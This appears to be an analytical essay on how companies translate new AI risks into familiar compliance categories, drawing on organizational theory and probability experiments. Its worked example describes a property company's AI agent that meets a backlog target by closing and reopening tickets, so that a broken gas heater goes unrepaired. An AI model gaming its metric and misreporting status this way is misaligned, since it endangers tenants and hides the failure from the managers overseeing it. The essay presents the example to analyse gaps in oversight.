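# How companies fold new AI risks into familiar compliance categories

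## How companies sort and assign risks

Companies sort risks into categories such as legal, financial, privacy, cybersecurity and reputational risk. Each category has a department with its own staff, vocabulary and methods. Occasionally a new risk fits none of these categories, as happened with some new chemicals and with climate change, and as is happening now with artificial intelligence (AI). Companies often hand such a risk to an existing department, whose staff then describe it in the terms they already use. *Organizations, risk translation, and the ecology of risks* (Hardy and Maguire, 2020) calls this risk translation, in which an organization manages a more familiar risk in place of the unfamiliar one.

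It is debatable whether companies should fold AI risks into existing compliance categories. An existing category provides budget, staff and authority immediately, while a company that waits for a perfect description of a new danger may do nothing about it for years. But a company that uses an existing category may overlook whatever is new about the risk. Both outcomes depend on ordinary risk management procedures, which are much the same in a retailer, a bank and an AI developer.

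### Registers, lines and committees

Enterprise risk management is the company-wide system for listing risks in a register, scoring them, assigning owners and reporting to the board. COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017), a guide from a group of five accounting and auditing associations, defines it more broadly to include the culture and practices an organization uses to manage risk as it sets and carries out its strategy. COSO says enterprise risk management is not a department and is more than a list. The list is still very important because companies use it to inform people higher up about risks.

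*Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, gives a template for such a register. Each risk has a row, and the twelve columns include its category, likelihood, impact, planned response and owner, the person responsible for it. Likelihood multiplied by impact gives the exposure. A one-in-fifty chance each year of losing $5 million is an exposure of $100,000 a year. Staff rank the risks by exposure. At each higher level of the company, they merge the registers from below, using the category column to combine entries on a common theme. A short list of the most serious risks eventually reaches the board. A risk filed under cybersecurity may therefore reach the board only as part of a cybersecurity total.

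Auditors divide the people who do this work into three lines. The IIA (2020), the Institute of Internal Auditors, set out the current form of the model:

- The first line consists of the business units, which make and sell the product and manage the risks of doing so.
- The second line consists of the risk and compliance functions, such as information security or legal compliance, which advise the business units, monitor them and challenge their decisions.
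- The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and answers to the board.

The institute replaced that paper in July 2026, but *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the core structure is the same.

In this arrangement, independence does not always come with authority. Internal auditors protect their independence by staying out of management decisions, so they can warn the board about a project but cannot halt it. Compliance staff are closer to the decisions. Their head may report directly to the board, and some regulated financial institutions are legally required to arrange this. Even then, the IIA says these functions are "never fully independent from management". The board has both independence and authority, but it meets occasionally and sees summaries. Directors often split oversight among committees for audit, risk,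 finance or pay, so a new risk has to be assigned at that level too.

### Harm to the company and harm to outsiders

The impact column depends on whose losses the company counts. Quinn and colleagues say the main purpose of enterprise risk management is to safeguard the enterprise's own mission, finances and reputation, but their definition of cybersecurity risk also includes possible harm to individuals, other organizations and the nation. Harm to outsiders tends to be left out when directors compare risks by their effect on the enterprise. If a company makes public safety part of its mission, harm to the public counts directly. Otherwise it counts only when it leads to a lawsuit, a fine or a lost sale.

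Suppose a plant has a 1 percent chance each year of doing $10 million of damage to its neighbors, and the company expects to pay for a tenth of it. The expected damage is $100,000 a year, but the company's risk register shows only $10,000. If a lawyer finds a way to remove the liability, the register entry falls to zero even though the neighbors face the same risk as before.

Harm to the public and harm to the company often go together. Hardy and Maguire give the example of a warning sign on a wet supermarket floor, which protects shoppers from falling and the supermarket from lawsuits if they do. Hutter and Power, in *Organizational encounters with risk*, focus more on cases where these interests conflict. They describe organizations as producing and exporting risk as well as handling it, and suggest that organizations can make themselves safer "at the expense of citizens". Hardy, Maguire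 and colleagues (2020), in *Organizing risk*, contrast investors, who bear the risks of their gambles and collect the rewards, with companies that profit from activities that endanger employees, consumers or neighbors. They note that regulators typically step in when companies put others at risk in this way. That division of labor helps explain why company systems center on the company, since executives and directors owe duties to the enterprise and someone else is supposed to protect the public. This division works less well for a new risk, which may arrive before any regulator has rules for it.

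Materiality, the test of what a company must tell its investors, has the same focus. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about shareholder voting, that a fact left out of a company's disclosure is material if a reasonable shareholder would very probably have considered it important in deciding how to vote. Courts now use a broader wording, under which a fact is material if it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available to an investor.

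The case of Matrixx, a drug company, shows how injury to outsiders can pass this test. Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Gives Guidance on Materiality Standard Under Federal Securities Laws* recounts that Matrixx had kept quiet about reports that its main product was harming users, and argued that such reports were not material unless they were statistically significant. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the company in 2011. According to CCH's *Supreme Court Oral Argument in Materiality Case Notes Deference Due to SEC*, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US disclosure law, had argued that investors would want to know about evidence of a serious side effect because consumers and regulators may react to it in ways that move the share price. This reasoning benefited patients, since it favored disclosure before the science was settled. But it counted their injuries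 only because of the possible effect on the share price, so it would not have covered an injury that had no such effect.

The SEC is now putting more weight on the materiality test. In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*, Atkins (2026) called materiality the agency's founding mandate and described a review of Regulation S-K, the rules on what companies must include in their filings besides the accounts. Some commenters have proposed in letters to the SEC that companies be allowed to omit anything immaterial, even where a specific rule asks for it. If the SEC adopts that idea, filings will cover less of the harm that doesn't affect the company financially.

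### Novel risks and what translation leaves over

A risk is novel when its harm, likelihood or causes are too unfamiliar to assess by the usual methods. Hardy and Maguire's examples include genetically modified organisms, nanotechnology and bird flu. Such a risk has no obvious category in the register, and any figures entered for its likelihood and impact would mean little.

Companies can get around the difficulty by translating the risk into one they can estimate. A manufacturer that cannot tell whether a substance is dangerous can still estimate what a ban would cost, and a shop that sells the substance can estimate how many customers would object. Sometimes people translate a risk on purpose, because describing it differently moves the responsibility to somebody else. Hardy and Maguire think it plausible that with novel risks the change of meaning is often unintended, since no one can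 work out the translation's benefits and drawbacks in advance. It may happen as people try to put a name to a confusing situation, which organizational researchers call sensemaking.

The remainder is the part of a new risk that no one measures or is responsible for once a company has placed the risk in a familiar category. The supermarket's sign leaves little remainder because it serves both the shopper and the legal department. The remainder is large when a company could manage the familiar risk perfectly without reducing the original danger.

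Five marks distinguish a risk that has become a separate category from one that a company is still managing as something else:

1. It has its own definition.
2. It has its own measure.
3. It has a named owner.
4. It has a reporting line independent of the work that creates the risk.
5. Someone has the authority to delay or stop that work because of it.

The definition and the measure keep a risk from disappearing into a larger total when a company merges its risk registers. The owner, the reporting line and the authority determine whether anyone can act on the measurements. A company can have some of these five without the others. For example, if its head of AI risk reports to the head of AI products, the risk has an owner, but that owner isn't independent. Even having all five doesn't guarantee less harm, since a company may measure the wrong thing or never use its authority to stop harmful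 activity.

### A worked example: an AI agent at a property company

Suppose a company that manages rented apartments adopts an AI agent, a system that can act in other software as well as produce text. Managers let the agent read tenants' messages, book contractors and update repair tickets, and they instruct it to reduce the number of tickets that stay open for more than a week. Four departments review the agent before it launches.

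| Department | The part of the risk it takes | What its staff check |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Misuse of tenants' personal data | Which records the agent can read, and how long the vendor keeps them |
| Security | Intrusion and loss of data | The agent's passwords and permissions, and whether an outsider could hijack it with a planted message |
| Legal | Claims against the company | Whether the agent's promises bind the company, and who pays if it causes a loss |
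| Procurement | Failure of the vendor | Price, reliability, contract terms and the vendor's finances |

Each review deals with a real danger, and all four departments approve. The agent then meets its target by closing each ticket as soon as a contractor replies and opening a new one if the tenant writes again. The backlog halves within a month, but a tenant who reported a faulty gas heater waits three weeks for a visit, with a ticket that never looks more than a few days old.

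When an AI agent marks a tenant's repair ticket as resolved while the heater is still broken, no personal data has leaked, no one has broken in, and the vendor has kept to its contract. Legal staff will hear about the heater if the tenant is hurt and sues. Security staff had the most reason to expect this kind of failure, because Quinn and colleagues count loss of the "integrity" of information as a cybersecurity risk, and the ticket now contains false information. But a permissions check would have found nothing wrong, since the agent was allowed to close tickets. The risk left uncovered is that an agent with valid access, pursuing the goal its managers gave it, does something they would never have wanted.

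Formally, the maintenance manager owns this risk, because the three lines model makes her responsible for the risks of maintenance whatever tools the department uses. But her measure is the number of old tickets, and the agent succeeds on that measure. She could close much of the gap without a new risk category by having someone phone a random sample of tenants whose tickets the agent has closed. Someone would first have to notice that the four reviews did not cover this question. Quinn and colleagues observe that enterprises commonly treat a complex, adaptive system as a single source of risk, and they advise separating the risks that staff can know in advance from those that emerge from the system's behavior. Phone calls would not reveal everything, either. If other landlords run agents on the same underlying model, the same fault could appear in all of them at once, and no single company's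 risk register would show it.

### Companies that use AI and companies that build it

The property company uses AI, and most of the people its agent can hurt are its own tenants, who have a lease and can complain or go to court. A frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general AI models, has the same everyday concerns about privacy, contracts and security. It also creates risks to people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. The gravest is catastrophic risk, which means mass casualties or comparable harm caused by misuse of AI or by AI systems acting outside human control.

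A scoring system based on the company's own losses does particularly badly here, partly because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If an accident would do damage equal to ten times the developer's value, the developer's risk register can show at most a tenth of that damage, and an accident a hundred times as large would get the same score. There is also no record of past cases from which to estimate a likelihood. Several developers have written separate policies for such risks, known as frontier safety frameworks. A company that only uses AI usually has to decide whether an existing department can take on the risks that don't fit its existing categories, but for a frontier developer those may be most of the risk.

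### The case for an old category, and the case against

COSO remarks that "every risk could be considered a request for resources", and a request is more likely to succeed when it comes from a department with a budget. The property company's security staff could delay the agent's launch on the day they first heard of it, whereas a new AI risk office would have spent its first months hiring. Categories also cost money to run, and COSO reports that executives often complain about what risk management costs compared with its value. Hardy and Maguire recognize that translation loses something, but they find that it gives organizations a clearer basis and guide for action. Even a crude common format can help. Hardy and colleagues cite research by Jordan and others on risk maps, which are heavily simplified charts with known design flaws. The maps still helped different groups reach a shared understanding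 of the risks they faced.

The opposing argument is that people manage the risks the format shows them. Hardy and colleagues also cite Hall and Fernando's study of a non-governmental organization that applied standard risk metrics across very different divisions. Staff came to rely on the metrics without much reflection, local knowledge fell out of use, and the organization focused too much on compliance and too little on emerging threats. Van Asselt and Vos, whom Hardy and Maguire quote, go further, arguing that routines that work well for simple risks can hamper a responsible approach to uncertain ones. Approval from four departments may have this effect if it leads managers to believe that someone has already dealt with the risk.

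Nearly everyone on both sides agrees that the property company should do its privacy and security reviews, but they differ over what tends to happen afterwards. If the maintenance manager starts telephoning tenants in the second month, using the old categories will have delayed the company by a few weeks. But the safety of the tenant with the gas heater will depend on luck if the company closes the file after the fourth approval.

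## Theories of why new risks are put into old categories

Whether a company keeps looking for risks after its reviews may depend on why its staff used the old categories. An accident that doesn't fit the categories should change their minds if they used them to understand something confusing, but it may change very little if the categories protect a department's budget or the company's position in court. Organizational researchers have theories of both kinds. They developed most of them before companies had AI risks to classify, by studying accidents, strategy meetings, rival professions and civil rights law.

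### Sensemaking, step by step

Karl Weick (1936–2026), an American organizational psychologist, began developing the theory of sensemaking in the 1960s. *Sensemaking, Organizing, and Surpassing* (Weick, 2020) repeats the definition that he, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld gave in 2005: "the ongoing retrospective development of plausible images that rationalize what people are doing". On this definition, people act, look back at what happened, and settle on an account that makes their actions seem reasonable.

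To illustrate the steps, suppose a tenant complains to the property company that her heater still doesn't work, and a clerk finds that the AI agent has already closed her ticket.

1. Noticing: among a hundred other messages, this one strikes the clerk as odd.
2. Bracketing: she sets the message and the closed ticket apart from everything else and treats them as one event.
3. Labelling: she calls the event a duplicate ticket, an error the office has dealt with for years.
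4. Acting on the label: she merges the two tickets, as the office always does with duplicates.
5. Keeping the label: the ticket list looks right again, so she reads the next such message as a duplicate too.

Old categories influence the clerk even before he or she chooses a word. According to TheorizeIt's *Theory of Organizational Sensemaking*, an online summary, mental models from earlier experience affect what people notice and set apart. Colleagues can then share the word and attach a procedure to it, which they can't do with a hunch. *Unexpected events in project implementation* (2021) quotes Weick's phrase "a cue in a frame is what makes sense". People interpret a new event using frames they already have, so they usually give it an old name.

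Weick's *Sensemaking in Organizations* (1995) lists seven properties of sensemaking, the last of which is that plausibility drives it rather than accuracy. An account only has to be good enough for people to carry on. That is often sensible, since the clerk has other tenants to answer and most apparent duplicates probably are duplicates. Sally Maitlis, an Oxford researcher whom Butcher quotes in *Karl Weick Embracing Curiosity in the Face of Uncertainty*, agrees that people need plausible accounts to act. But she worries that the first one reduces anxiety and so ends the inquiry, as organizations move too fast "from weak signals to familiar categories".

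Acting on a label can also produce evidence for it. In Weick's example from intensive care, doctors may predict that an extremely premature infant will die and withdraw life support because of the prediction. The infant's death then seems to confirm the prediction. The doctors may have been right, but they can't learn that from the outcome. A company's incident records could come to support a label in the same way. If staff classify AI failures as security incidents, they will collect data on intrusions, and in a few years most of the AI failures in their records will be intrusions.

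Weick also describes a bias towards similarity, which arises because people prefer a small jolt to a large one. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, NASA staff had come to treat anomalies in the shuttle's performance as routine. Weick recommends believing a category and doubting it at the same time. Wildland firefighters post lookouts and stay in contact based on what they believe about the fire, but they also mark escape routes and safety zones in case they are wrong. A company could file an AI risk under security and still decide in advance what it would do if the problem turned out to be something else.

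In this theory, people can choose the wrong label without being careless or self-interested. Two F-15 pilots shot down two friendly helicopters over Iraq in April 1994, killing 26 people. Scott Snook, whose analysis Weick admires, concluded that he might have made the same mistake in their place. The shootdown was a disruptive episode, but most risks enter a register on an ordinary day, when someone fills in a form. Sandberg and Tsoukas (2014), in *Making sense of the sensemaking perspective*, list an exclusive focus on disruptive episodes among the theory's main limitations. Schildt and co-authors point to another gap, noting that several reviews have found the effects of power on sensemaking poorly understood. For example, the clerk's manager has a target of keeping the list of old tickets short, so he might prefer to see a ticket marked "duplicate".

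### Threats and opportunities

Dutton and Jackson applied the psychology of categories to company strategy in *Categorizing Strategic Issues* (1987). They argued that once a manager puts an issue into a category, she tends to assume it has the category's typical features, including ones she hasn't observed. Their categories were threat, which is typically negative, likely to bring a loss and hard to control, and opportunity, which is typically positive, likely to bring a gain and easier to control. According to *Strategic Issues*, a review of the literature, researchers have used this scheme more than any other to sort such issues.

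Experimental evidence supports the link between an issue's features and its label. In *Discerning threats and opportunities*, Jackson and Dutton (1988) identified the features that managers associate with threats and with opportunities, then showed in an experiment that those features lead people to perceive one or the other. There was less evidence that the label affects what the company does. Dutton and Jackson had proposed that it changes how far top executives take part in a decision, but Ashmos, Duchon and Bodensteiner, in *Linking Issue Labels And Managerial Actions*, observed that this idea still lacked empirical support when they began studying it.

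If the theory is right, departmental labels should shape what people assume in the same way. Someone who hears that an AI failure is a privacy problem will tend to assume that it concerns personal records, that a law already covers it, and that deleting data will help. The label "opportunity" may matter even more. An AI product usually already has a sponsor and a revenue forecast when it reaches a company's reviewers, and managers who see it as an opportunity will tend to assume that they control it and be slow to ask what happens if they don't.

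### How a company's structure directs attention

The available labels also depend on who is in the meeting. *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (Ocasio, 1997) explains what companies do by how they distribute their decision-makers' attention. Ocasio took the idea from Herbert Simon, who argued in 1947 that people can consider only a few things at once and that organizations influence which ones. Attention, as Ocasio uses the term, includes noticing, interpreting, and spending time and effort on both "issues" (the available categories of problem and opportunity) and "answers" (the available routines, projects and procedures).

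He argues that what decision-makers do depends on the issues and answers they focus on, that their focus depends on their situation, and that the company's rules, resources and relationships determine which situations they face.

Ocasio supports his claim about the effect of situations with field experiments on littering by Robert Cialdini and colleagues. People littered less in clean places than in dirty ones, and least where there was a single piece of litter. They also littered less after an accomplice of the researchers dropped something in an otherwise clean place. Imitation would have had the opposite effect, so the lone piece of litter probably reminded people of the rule against littering. Ocasio expects similar effects in a committee. Its members will probably think more about manufacturing if they meet in a factory, and its agenda determines how long they spend on each problem.

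Issues and answers influence each other. Managers are more likely to see value in an answer if the company already has the staff and routines for it, and in a new situation they look for analogies with what they already know how to handle. They will therefore tend to apply the data breach procedure to a new AI risk that resembles a breach in one respect. Maitlis reads Weick as making a similar point, that leaders may not really see a weak signal if their organization has no means of responding to it.

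Ocasio adds that departments value the same issue differently because each has its own part of the work. Hutter and Power expect engineers and accountants to have very different ideas of which risks matter, and note that company directors often see risk differently from the staff who carry out their programs. So all four reviewers at the property company could have done thorough work without any of them asking whether the agent had a sensible goal.

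The same mechanism can direct attention towards something new. Bill Gates saw exploiting each new shift in computer technology as Microsoft's biggest competitive challenge, and IBM's early misreading of the personal computer served as a warning. Ocasio credits this way of thinking with Microsoft's rapid response to Netscape, an early maker of web browsers. But Netscape threatened Microsoft's own market, and a company has less reason to watch for new risks to other people.

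### Who counts as knowing about a risk

Before their study of risk translation, Hardy and Maguire (2016) examined how modern societies talk about risk. They use the philosopher Michel Foucault's idea of a discourse, a set of related texts and practices that makes some ways of discussing a subject seem normal and others illegitimate. In what they call the dominant discourse of risk, a risk is an adverse event whose probability and magnitude experts can discover by scientific methods. Experts' judgments count as "assessments", while everyone else's count as mere "perceptions".

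Hardy and Maguire describe three modes in which people organize risk. In the prospective mode, experts estimate a danger in advance by extrapolating from past data, and managers act on the estimate. In the real-time mode, the danger is already unfolding, and front-line staff follow experts' plans while more senior people supervise. In the retrospective mode, an inquiry decides who caused the harm, who suffered it and who should have prevented it.

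All three usually rely on past experience, so they work best for dangers that resemble earlier ones. TEPCO, which owned the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, had not considered a tsunami a significant risk to the plant. When one knocked out the plant's cooling in March 2011, employees had to judge the danger of a meltdown while risking their lives to prevent it. The people closest to a danger may also know things that no assessment includes. Coal miners listen for pops, which indicate methane pressure, and for bumps, which mean that the pillars holding up the roof are giving way. Similarly, the property company's tenants know which heaters are cold, but the company treats its ticket data as a measurement and their messages as complaints.

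Experts can also hide their ignorance by putting a number on what they don't know. Hutter and Power cite research by March and Shapira suggesting that managers ignore very unlikely outcomes, however much is at stake. They suspect that the phrase "high-impact, low-probability event" is sometimes just an acceptable way of saying that nobody knows.

For unfamiliar risks, Hardy and Maguire recommend questioning the experts' models and considering evidence from the people exposed to the danger. They expect this to be difficult because the experts who would lose authority are the ones everyone considers qualified to decide. Even a successful reform may add to what they call riskification, in which people increasingly organize in the name of risk. Their paper is theoretical, and its cases illustrate the argument without testing it. It also does not explain which department will receive a new risk,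 since lawyers, security engineers and auditors can all produce expert assessments.

### Departments that compete for the work

A department can gain a great deal from how a new risk is labeled. *The System of Professions* (1988), by the sociologist Andrew Abbott, focuses on how professions compete for control over tasks, which he calls jurisdiction. Members of a profession keep jurisdiction by diagnosing problems, reasoning about them and prescribing treatments. If their knowledge is abstract enough, they can also redescribe another profession's problem as one of their own. For example, the clergy once handled people's personal troubles, but neurologists and then psychiatrists took over their treatment. New technology starts such contests because it creates tasks that no profession yet controls.

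Several professions can claim an AI agent as their responsibility. Lawyers can diagnose it as a source of liability, security engineers as a new route for attackers, and privacy officers as a new use of personal data. Each group may be sincere, and each has a treatment ready. If Weick is right, the label that lasts is the first one that seems plausible to the people involved. In Abbott's theory, it is the one whose profession can best defend its claim, so a well-staffed department could take over the risk even if its diagnosis came late and fitted badly. Abbott's reasoning also suggests that no profession will compete for a danger that has no treatment, since taking it on would bring little but blame.

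Hardy and colleagues also connect labels with power, arguing in their 2020 review that translating a risk changes the power relations among the people involved as well as the meaning of the risk. Hardy and Maguire had examined one such translation in their study of the chemical bisphenol A.

### Protecting the organization

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, bases his explanation on fear of blame. He distinguishes a primary risk, such as a collapsing roof, from the secondary risk to the reputation of whoever was supposed to deal with it. A surveyor who fills a report with disclaimers, for example, is less likely to lose a lawsuit but does not make the roof any safer. In *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), Power argues that risk management has become more defensive and more concerned with secondary risks, and that this shift may itself pose serious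 risks to society.

Reputation is an unusually broad risk category because almost any event might embarrass a company. A security department, by contrast, can reasonably say that a risk has nothing to do with security. Power's *Risky business* concludes that if everything can threaten reputation, managing reputation means managing everything. A company can therefore always file a new risk under reputation if it fits nowhere else. But companies usually judge reputational risk by press coverage and public opinion, which may show no sign of trouble for years while people are being hurt unnoticed.

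Power also describes how companies put numbers on uncertainty. According to a review of his later book, *Organized Uncertainty*, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal, helped to merge internal control, audit and risk management. Companies then managed uncertainty by treating it as a risk with a specific probability and impact, whether or not anyone knew what those were.

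A company may describe risk in terms of its own losses without being defensive. Bednarek, Chalkias and Jarzabkowski (2021), in *Managing risk as a duality of harm and benefit*, studied 35 insurers through interviews, meetings and documents. These insurers focused on managing their own portfolios of policies. An earthquake in Japan meant claims that could exhaust their capital, so they had to decide how much of that exposure to keep for profit and how much to pass to reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. Some prioritized protection and others profit, but neither choice made buildings safer. Insurance is a special case because its business is taking on other people's financial losses, but these insurers did not need to fear blame to treat an earthquake as a financial risk to themselves.

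### Shaping what counts as compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how companies respond once a law is passed. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employment discrimination but did not define it precisely, so employers had to work out how to comply. Many wrote equal opportunity policies, opened offices to administer them and set up grievance procedures. Personnel specialists promoted these measures as protection against lawsuits, often before courts had agreed that they were.

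In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues examined about a thousand federal employment discrimination decisions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly accepted the measures as signs of fair treatment and deferred to them. Edelman calls this legal endogeneity, meaning that part of the content of a law comes from the organizations it is supposed to regulate. The danger is symbolic compliance, in which policies, offices and paperwork show attention to a rule whether or not they reduce the harm it is meant to prevent. Edelman thought some of these measures had substance. Some grievance procedures help employees, for example, but a court that checks only whether a procedure exists can't tell which ones do. Waldman later applied her theory to technology companies, using interviews with privacy professionals.

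Edelman's mechanism also doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith. A compliance officer may believe in the grievance procedure, and a judge with little time may find it the clearest evidence available. The harm arises when the employer, its advisers and the courts all rely on the same document and none checks what happens to employees.

### Four predictions

Together, these theories suggest four predictions about what happens to a new risk, though none of the researchers stated them in this form.

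1. A new risk goes to the department whose tools fit part of it. Ocasio's ready-made answers and Abbott's treatments both point this way. The prediction would fail if companies usually gave new risks to staff who had no relevant procedure, or created a new team at the start.
2. The department restates the risk as harm to the company. This follows from Power's secondary risk and from registers that count the company's own losses. Evidence against it would be staff who went on recording harm to outsiders that the company would never have to pay for.
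3. The department manages the parts for which it already has a measure, and the rest has no owner. Hardy and Maguire's account of expert knowledge explains why the unmeasured parts look less real, and Abbott's explains why nobody competes for them. A department that developed a new measure for the remainder, or put someone in charge of it, would be a counterexample.
4. Once a law names the risk, documented procedure grows faster than evidence of reduced harm. This is Edelman's theory applied to a new subject. It would fail if companies, courts or regulators routinely asked whether the procedures worked and changed them when they did not.

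Some of these predictions are more informative than others. The first would come true even in a well-run company, because sensible managers would also send a new risk to the staff best equipped to deal with some of it. The third matters most, because a company that measures and assigns the remainder has avoided the main danger of translation, whatever it calls the risk. The fourth needs several years of evidence. Any honest safety program produces documents before results, so a gap between the two means little in the first year. It would be much better evidence of symbolic compliance if it lasted five years and nobody tried to measure the harm.

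### What would separate the theories

The first three predictions could hold because of either habit or self-interest, so confirming them would not show which theory is correct. The theories differ more clearly about what happens after a shock. Suppose a company files an AI agent's risks under security, and the agent then causes a death while using valid permissions. If staff kept the label only because it seemed plausible, they should now abandon it, since no one broke in. If the security department benefits from the label, the company should keep it, and the department may even use the death to ask for more staff.

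The survival of a label wouldn't show that anyone has an interest in keeping it, because people can fail to revise beliefs even when they have no such interest. *More and Less Effective Updating* (Christianson, 2019) compared 19 teams of emergency department staff in a medical simulation in which a piece of equipment was unexpectedly broken. Some teams revised their first interpretation more effectively than others, though nobody's budget depended on whether the equipment worked. NASA's experience also suggests that people who see a series of small anomalies may never find them shocking, even taken together.

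A better test would compare companies that had similar accidents but differed in what their departments stood to lose. Private interviews with engineers would also help. If engineers say that a risk has nothing to do with security, but it stays in the security register for another two years, the register no longer reflects what they believe. The explanations also differ on what, other than an accident, should lead a company to drop an old label.

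| What keeps the old label in place | What should dislodge it |
|---|---|
| Staff find it plausible (sensemaking) | Evidence they can't explain away |
| Agendas, roles and budgets direct attention to it (attention) | A reorganization that gives the risk its own meeting or staff |
| Only expert measurements count as knowledge (risk discourse) | Decision-makers accept evidence from the people exposed |
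| A department holds the work (competing professions) | A rival department makes a stronger claim |
| It protects the organization from blame (secondary risk) | Outsiders start blaming the organization for the original harm |
| Courts and regulators accept the paperwork (legal endogeneity) | A court or regulator demands proof of results |

Different theories may also explain the same company's behavior at different times. The clerk who first called the tenant's message a duplicate had nothing to gain by it. If the company later buys software for removing duplicates and hires a team to run it, that team will have a reason to keep finding them. A researcher who interviewed the clerk in the first week would probably conclude that Weick was right, while one who read the team's budget requests three years later might prefer Abbott's explanation.

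## Experiments on how categories change judgements of risk

Psychologists can study habit separately from self-interest because people in a laboratory have no department to protect. Since the 1970s, psychologists have asked people to estimate the chances of events on a list, varying only how the list is divided. The division usually changes the estimates, even among people who know the subject well. Researchers disagree about why, and the size of the effect varies widely.

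### The car that won't start

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. Engineers use fault trees for hazards such as nuclear power, where they have little experience, and someone has to decide which branches to draw. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when large branches are missing from a fault tree for a car that won't start.

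In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe showing 93 college students a full tree of reasons a car might not start. It had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems". Another 29 students saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without battery, fuel and engine. Each student imagined 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and estimated how many of the delays each branch caused. Both pruned trees kept "all other problems", so students who thought of a missing cause could count it there. The researchers later repeated the task with garage mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

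| Who saw a pruned tree | "All other problems" on the full tree | Consistent answer on the pruned tree | Actual answer on the pruned tree | Share of the removed delays that reappeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students (no starting, ignition or mischief) | 7.8 | 46.8 | 14.0 | 16% |
| Students (no battery, fuel or engine) | 7.8 | 61.1 | 22.7 | 28% |
| Mechanics (no starting, ignition or mischief) | 6.0 | 44.1 | 21.5 | 41% |

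If people who saw a pruned tree had judged consistently, they would have given "all other problems" as many delays as people with the full tree gave to that category and the missing branches together. Instead, they moved most of the delays from the missing branches to the branches they could still see. For example, students blamed the battery for 26 delays in 100 on the full tree and for 43 when the starting, ignition and mischief branches were missing. A second study found the same pattern. People in that study who saw a pruned tree also gave a lower overall chance that a car would fail to start, so leaving out a category can make the total danger look smaller.

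Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. But the mechanics did better in the table, moving 41 percent of the missing delays to "all other problems", compared with 16 percent for students with the same tree. The size of their advantage is uncertain because only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one.

The consistent answers in this experiment come from other people's estimates, which may also be wrong, rather than from counts of real breakdowns. The results therefore show that the list affects people's estimates, but not which list gives the best ones. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people thought a branch more important when they saw it split into two, whereas adding detail to the tree had only small effects.

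### Explanations for the missing risks

The original researchers attributed this to the availability heuristic. People tend to judge an event likely if they can easily imagine or remember it, and a pruned tree doesn't remind them of the missing causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation against two others, ambiguity and credibility. Ambiguity means that a student may be unsure where an unlisted problem belongs and count a faulty starter under "battery". Credibility means that she may trust whoever drew the tree to have included every important cause. That trust would be fairly reasonable, and an employee might trust the company's risk register in the same way.

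Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argued that these explanations were not enough. They suggested that people start by giving every category an equal share of the probability, then adjust too little for what they know. Estimates therefore depend on how the possibilities are divided into categories, an effect Fox and Clemen call partition dependence.

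*Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) describes an experiment that tests whether categories change estimates because people spread probability evenly across them or because the categories remind people of possibilities. People estimated the chance that a business school other than Wharton would come top of the next *Business Week* ranking. Mentioning Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford as examples within that one category did not raise the estimate, but giving each school its own category did. If risk registers work the same way, adding "including AI agents" to the cybersecurity line will have little effect on the scores, but giving AI agents their own line will change them.

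The results of another experiment are hard to explain by participants' trust in the list of categories. Business students estimated the probability that two stock indexes, the NASDAQ and the much less familiar Jakarta index, would end the year in each of four ranges. The last digit of each student's phone number determined which set of ranges went with which index, so the students could see that the ranges carried no information about either index. For Jakarta, the median estimate for "4,000 or below" was 25 percent when it was one of the four ranges and 75 percent when it was split into three of them, exactly what dividing the probability equally among the ranges would give. For the NASDAQ, which the students knew better, the estimates were 25 and 50 percent.

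### A formula for equal shares

A simple formula describes these results:

judged probability = w(1/n) + (1 − w)p

Here n is the number of categories on the list, p is the probability that the evidence supports, and w is the weight the person gives to equal shares. Someone with a w of 0 follows the evidence, while someone with a w of 1 ignores it and divides the probability equally among the categories. If an event covers several categories, its judged probability is the sum of theirs. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, proposed a model of this kind and found experimental support for it.

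Results from experts give a rough idea of w. Fox and Clemen asked members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study or practice the estimation of probabilities, how large the society would be in five years. Half of them saw five ranges, one of which was "more than 1,000", and their median estimate for that range was 12 percent. The others saw five ranges with four above 1,000, and their median estimates for those four added up to 27 percent. The equal share rose by 60 points between the lists and the estimate by 15, so w was about 0.25. The same calculation gives 0.5 for the students' NASDAQ estimates and 1 for Jakarta. These values summarize the results but don't test the formula, because with two unknowns it can fit almost any pair of numbers. They do agree with Fox and Clemen's finding that the bias is weaker in people who know more about the subject.

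The formula does not fully explain the fault tree results. Pruning merged four of the seven categories into one, leaving four in total, so even a w of 1 would lower the estimate by only 32 points. The two groups of students were 33 and 38 points below the consistent answer. Their w must also have been below 1, because on the full tree they attributed five times as many delays to the battery as to mischief. Forgetting, confusion or trust in the diagram probably added to the effect, and Fox, Bardolet and Lieb also attribute the results only partly to equal shares.

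### The formula applied to a risk register

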